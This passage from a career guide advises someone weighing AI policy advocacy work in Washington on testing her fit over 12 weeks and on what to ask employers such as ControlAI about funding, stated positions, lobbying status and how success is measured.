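| 5–8 | Draw an influence map for the bill and talk to five practitioners | They correct the map and suggest other people to meet |
| 9–12 | Revise the brief and the map, then ask the legislator's office for a meeting | An aide asks a question that the brief didn't answer |

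The five practitioners should be a legislative aide, an advocate, a think tank researcher, a strategy consultant and someone who has left the field, who will probably be the frankest about its disadvantages. She can ask each of them what they did last week, what they would cut from the brief and who is missing from the map. Five conversations are enough to test her interest but not to build a network. 80,000 Hours says 20 to 30 are not unusual for someone trying to enter a new area of Washington policy.

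At the start, she should also write down where she expects the bill to be after 12 weeks. If she is wrong, she will learn more about the legislature by working out why than she did from the brief.

Someone may be suited to advocacy if she wants to know what a bill's opponents are worried about, willingly rewrites a brief after criticism, and doesn't have to force herself to send follow-up emails. She may be a poor fit if she resents adapting her message to people who disagree with her, or feels that a compromise would be a betrayal. Someone who keeps postponing meetings to do more research may prefer a think tank. Consulting might suit someone who enjoys mapping out a policy problem and finding the flaws in other people's plans, but doesn't want to speak for a cause.

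The bill's fate doesn't measure her ability, and neither do a few awkward meetings, since ControlAI expects its advisers to be far more effective after six months. The test also can't show how she would feel after three years without a victory, so she should ask the practitioners about that.

### Questions for an employer

Even a permanent contract is only as secure as the organisation's funding, so candidates should first ask how many months of salaries it has in the bank, what share of its income comes from its largest funder, and when that funder's grant ends. An organisation with four months of money may still be worth joining, but candidates should know how little it has before they move to Washington.

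She should then ask what the organisation wants and what it would refuse to support. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence, while Americans for Responsible Innovation wants rules that protect the public and still encourage innovation. Someone who agrees with one could be unhappy working at the other. PauseAI required its communications director to support an international treaty to pause AI development. She could also ask whether staff have ever publicly defended a position they privately thought was wrong, and what happened when they objected.

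An organisation's legal form affects the daily work. ControlAI's American arm and AI Policy Network are 501(c)(4) organisations, while The Future Society is a charity, so its American staff must be more careful about how much they lobby. A candidate can ask whether she would have to register as a lobbyist, who checks the organisation's compliance, and whether the job could make it harder to work in government later.

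Finally, she should ask how her manager would judge a year in which no bill passed. ControlAI reports that by May 2026 it had briefed more than 160 British parliamentarians and that more than 110 lawmakers supported its campaign. An adviser can plan each week around targets like these, but both numbers could keep rising without making a law any more likely. She could ask what the organisation would change if that happened, and whether it has ever dropped a campaign that was meeting its targets.
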